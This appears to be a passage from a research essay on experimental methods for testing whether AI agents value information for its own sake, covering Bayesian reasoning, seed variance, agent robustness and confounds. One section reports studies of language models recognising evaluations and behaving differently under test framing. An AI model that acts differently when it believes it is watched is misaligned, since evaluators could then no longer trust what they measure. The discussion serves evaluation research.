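These likelihoods are illustrative. In a real experiment, they would come from the reference agents, and ten agents of each kind provide only rough estimates. If nine of ten behave as predicted, the true rate could be from about 56% to almost 100%. The conclusion also depends on the priors. If terminal valuation starts at 5% and the other three explanations share the rest equally, the same results raise it to only 44%.

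Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the results are independent for each kind of agent. For example, a habitual agent that pays in the first test must be no more likely than other habitual agents to pay in the second. This is doubtful, since all three results come from the same network. But if each likelihood is correct, the possible error is limited. No kind of agent can produce all three results more often than it produces the rarest one, so the probability of all three is at most 0.05 for instrumental agents and 0.1 each for habitual and mistaken ones. Terminal agents miss each result 10% of the time, so they produce all three at least 70% of the time. In the worst case, the probability of terminal valuation is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 74%.

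A shared fault distorts the result more if it also makes one of the likelihoods wrong. An agent that ignores an unfamiliar lock may also ignore an unfamiliar signal that blue tokens are worthless. Suppose mistaken agents that pay in the first test also pay in the second 80% of the time, rather than 10%. The probability of terminal valuation then falls to 55%, and the probability of mistaken expectation rises to 39%. The check on blue tokens in step 3 is meant to detect this fault.

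### Agents that are simply lost

An agent may also behave oddly in a test because the situation is unfamiliar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues studied this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), using HackAtari, a set of altered Atari video games. Most of the changes make the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one version stops all the cars. In Pong, one version keeps the opponent still while the ball approaches the agent.

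On 15 altered games, the agents did much worse than on the originals. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on ten of them. People who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of the altered versions, slightly worse on another, and clearly worse on a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Earlier research on Pong suggests why agents fail. The agents in that research had learned to locate the ball by watching the opponent's paddle, which normally follows it.

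Locking a choice also makes a task easier, and it could disrupt a network just as badly. The agent might then buy the useless fact without any reason that would apply in other tasks. It might also stop buying anything, which an experimenter could mistake for a correct judgement that the fact is useless. Brown and Young distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is incompetent. Only the first agent's behaviour is evidence about motive.

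The experimenter can check the agent's competence within the red and blue box test described earlier. The agent chooses which red box to open in the same trial in which the computer opens a blue one. If the agent opens the better red box and pays sensible prices for useful facts about the red boxes, it is unlikely to be buying facts about the blue ones out of general confusion.

### One training run is one case

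Differences between seeds can be larger than the effect under study. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with the same training setup and similar success in training succeeded in 26% to 67% of evaluations. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three training runs with the same reward, in which one measure of behavior was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant for its own run, so a researcher with only the second run would have been confident about the wrong sign for the other two.

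Repeated trials measure how much the results of one trained model vary, while additional seeds measure how much results vary between training runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a robot arm, reports both kinds of variation. Testing the same trained models again changed the outcome at 40 of 120 object placements, close to the 44 expected if outcomes varied independently by chance. But at one training size, one seed succeeded in six of ten attempts, while another failed all ten and failed all ten again when retested.

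Language models vary less in some settings. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that scores on multi-step tool use shifted by up to about 3% between random seeds, so a gap of two or three points between purchases of useful and useless facts would mean little without repeated runs.

### More than one motive

The Bayesian calculation treats the four explanations as exclusive, but one agent can fit several. Suppose an agent has λ = 0.2 and also believes that the lock fails one time in twenty. It values the useless fact at 0.33, with 0.18 coming from λ and 0.15 from its belief about the lock, so it buys the fact for 0.25. When the prize is worthless, only the 0.18 remains, so it refuses to pay 0.25. We would classify this agent as mistaken from the three tests, although more than half of what it would pay comes from valuing information for its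 own sake.

Measuring the indifference price in each test, as in step 5, avoids the error. For this agent, the price is 0.33 with the choice locked, 0.18 with the prize worthless and zero with the answer supplied. The drop from 0.33 to 0.18 measures the use it expects from the information, and the drop from 0.18 to zero measures its taste for information. If the agent had a habit of seeking information, the price would be above zero in the last test. This assumes that the motives add up, which the experimenter can check on reference agents built with two motives.

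Mixtures of the two motives may well be common. In a task that separates planning from habit, Moskovitz and colleagues found behavior between the two across much of the range of settings they tried. Agents may also differ from one another, so the experimenter should judge each one separately. If half of the 30 agents always bought the useless fact and half never did, the average of 50% would describe none of them.

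### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a small network trained only on boxes, a language model has encountered the idea of a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model rated the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. The benchmark measures whether models can detect tests when asked, not whether they notice them unprompted or act on what they notice.

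Open models are weaker at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on a similar task. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance, and the best scored 71%, against 82% for people. Some models that appeared to do well had only learned what benchmark questions look like. One version of Gemma 2 fell from 68% to 51% when the format no longer revealed the answer.

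Evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. Nayan and colleagues found that one model flatly refused 16.5% of requests presented as real but 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical. Across models, only one of 15 correlations between their different measures was significant, a strong negative correlation (−0.79) between detecting tests and resisting the effects of framing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. However, a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it didn't recognize the test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment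 because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

A model that recognises a test might have an instrumental reason to buy a useless fact, if it expects a grader to reward thoroughness, or to refuse it, if it expects a grader to reward thrift. To check for this, the experimenter can make the same offers once within realistic work and once as an obvious test. If the model buys useless facts only in the obvious test, the purchases probably depend on recognising the test.

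Language models are also trained on text about people who pay for useless information, and may simply continue the story. Schulz and Scheuber check for this by asking models from other developers to predict the result. They tried this on an experiment where GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after a text about trauma and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Three such models predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the experiment could not distinguish anxiety from a continuation of the text.

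For a model that learned to ask through reward, they suggest giving an untrained copy a written description of the training. If the copy also buys the useless fact, reading about the training was enough to produce the behavior. Leaving out this explanation could seriously distort the Bayesian calculation. Adding it with an equal prior and the same likelihoods as terminal valuation lowers the probability of terminal valuation from 83% to 45%.

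### Could every taste be a hidden use?

As Marklund and colleagues point out, a person who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may want to be healthy, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Whenever an agent buys a useless fact, a sceptic can likewise say that it wants some benefit nobody measured. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark that compares matched versions of tasks for language-model agents, concedes that its comparisons "do not exhaust all potential causes of model behaviour".

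But a benefit specific enough to explain a purchase also predicts where the purchases should stop:

| Proposed benefit | Asking should stop when |
|---|---|
| The fact will help in later trials | every trial stands alone, in training and in the test |
| The lock may fail | the agent sees that the computer has already opened the left box, with its contents still hidden |
| Knowing sooner brings the reward sooner | the reward arrives at the same step either way |
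| One known outcome takes less reasoning than two possible ones | reasoning carries no penalty |
| The user will appreciate thoroughness | the user says that further searches are unwelcome |

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model could pay to inspect any of 14 options before choosing one. It found the option it eventually chose early on, but inspected all 14, saying it wanted to make sure it was not missing a better one. It spent 134 to gain 93.29. After further training, the model stopped at eight inspections, which cost 27, and chose the same option. If the model before this training was really guarding against a missed opportunity, it should stop once it learns that none of the remaining options can be better. If it kept paying, the sceptic would need another benefit to explain the extra inspections.

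The experimenter should remove the proposed benefits one at a time and then all together. Suppose an agent can buy a fact for 0.25 and expects two separate benefits from it, each worth 0.30. If the experimenter removes either one, the other still justifies the price, so the agent keeps buying until both are gone. Testing only single removals would wrongly suggest that neither benefit mattered.

Psychologists have settled a dispute of this kind. Animals given shocks they can't control often fail to escape later shocks, even when they can. One theory held that the animals had learned that their actions made no difference. The other held that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. As Schulz and Scheuber recount, both theories predicted the same behavior in decades of shock experiments. Researchers then took rats that could end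 their shocks by turning a wheel and silenced the brain region thought to suppress passivity. The first theory predicted that these rats would later behave like other rats that had had control. Instead, a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which is what the second theory predicted.

If an agent still seeks information after testers remove five possible benefits, that makes it more likely that the agent values information for its own sake. It does not prove it, because a sceptic can always propose another benefit. Removing a benefit can also mislead testers, since a language model may treat a user's remark that searches are unwelcome as an order and stop searching, whatever it values.

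If the sceptic says that the benefit is simply having the information, that is the same explanation as terminal valuation, because the two make the same predictions. An agent that gives up reward for facts it knows to be useless is not seeking information for its use, even if it came to value information because information was useful in training.

An agent might falsely believe that information will bring some future benefit, and hold that belief whatever the evidence. If it expected the benefit to grow with the number of bits and not with the prize, it would make the same choices in every test in the table as an agent that values information for its own sake. Only evidence from inside the network could distinguish the two. For example, the experimenter might find a representation of the expected benefit and show that altering it changes what the agent buys.
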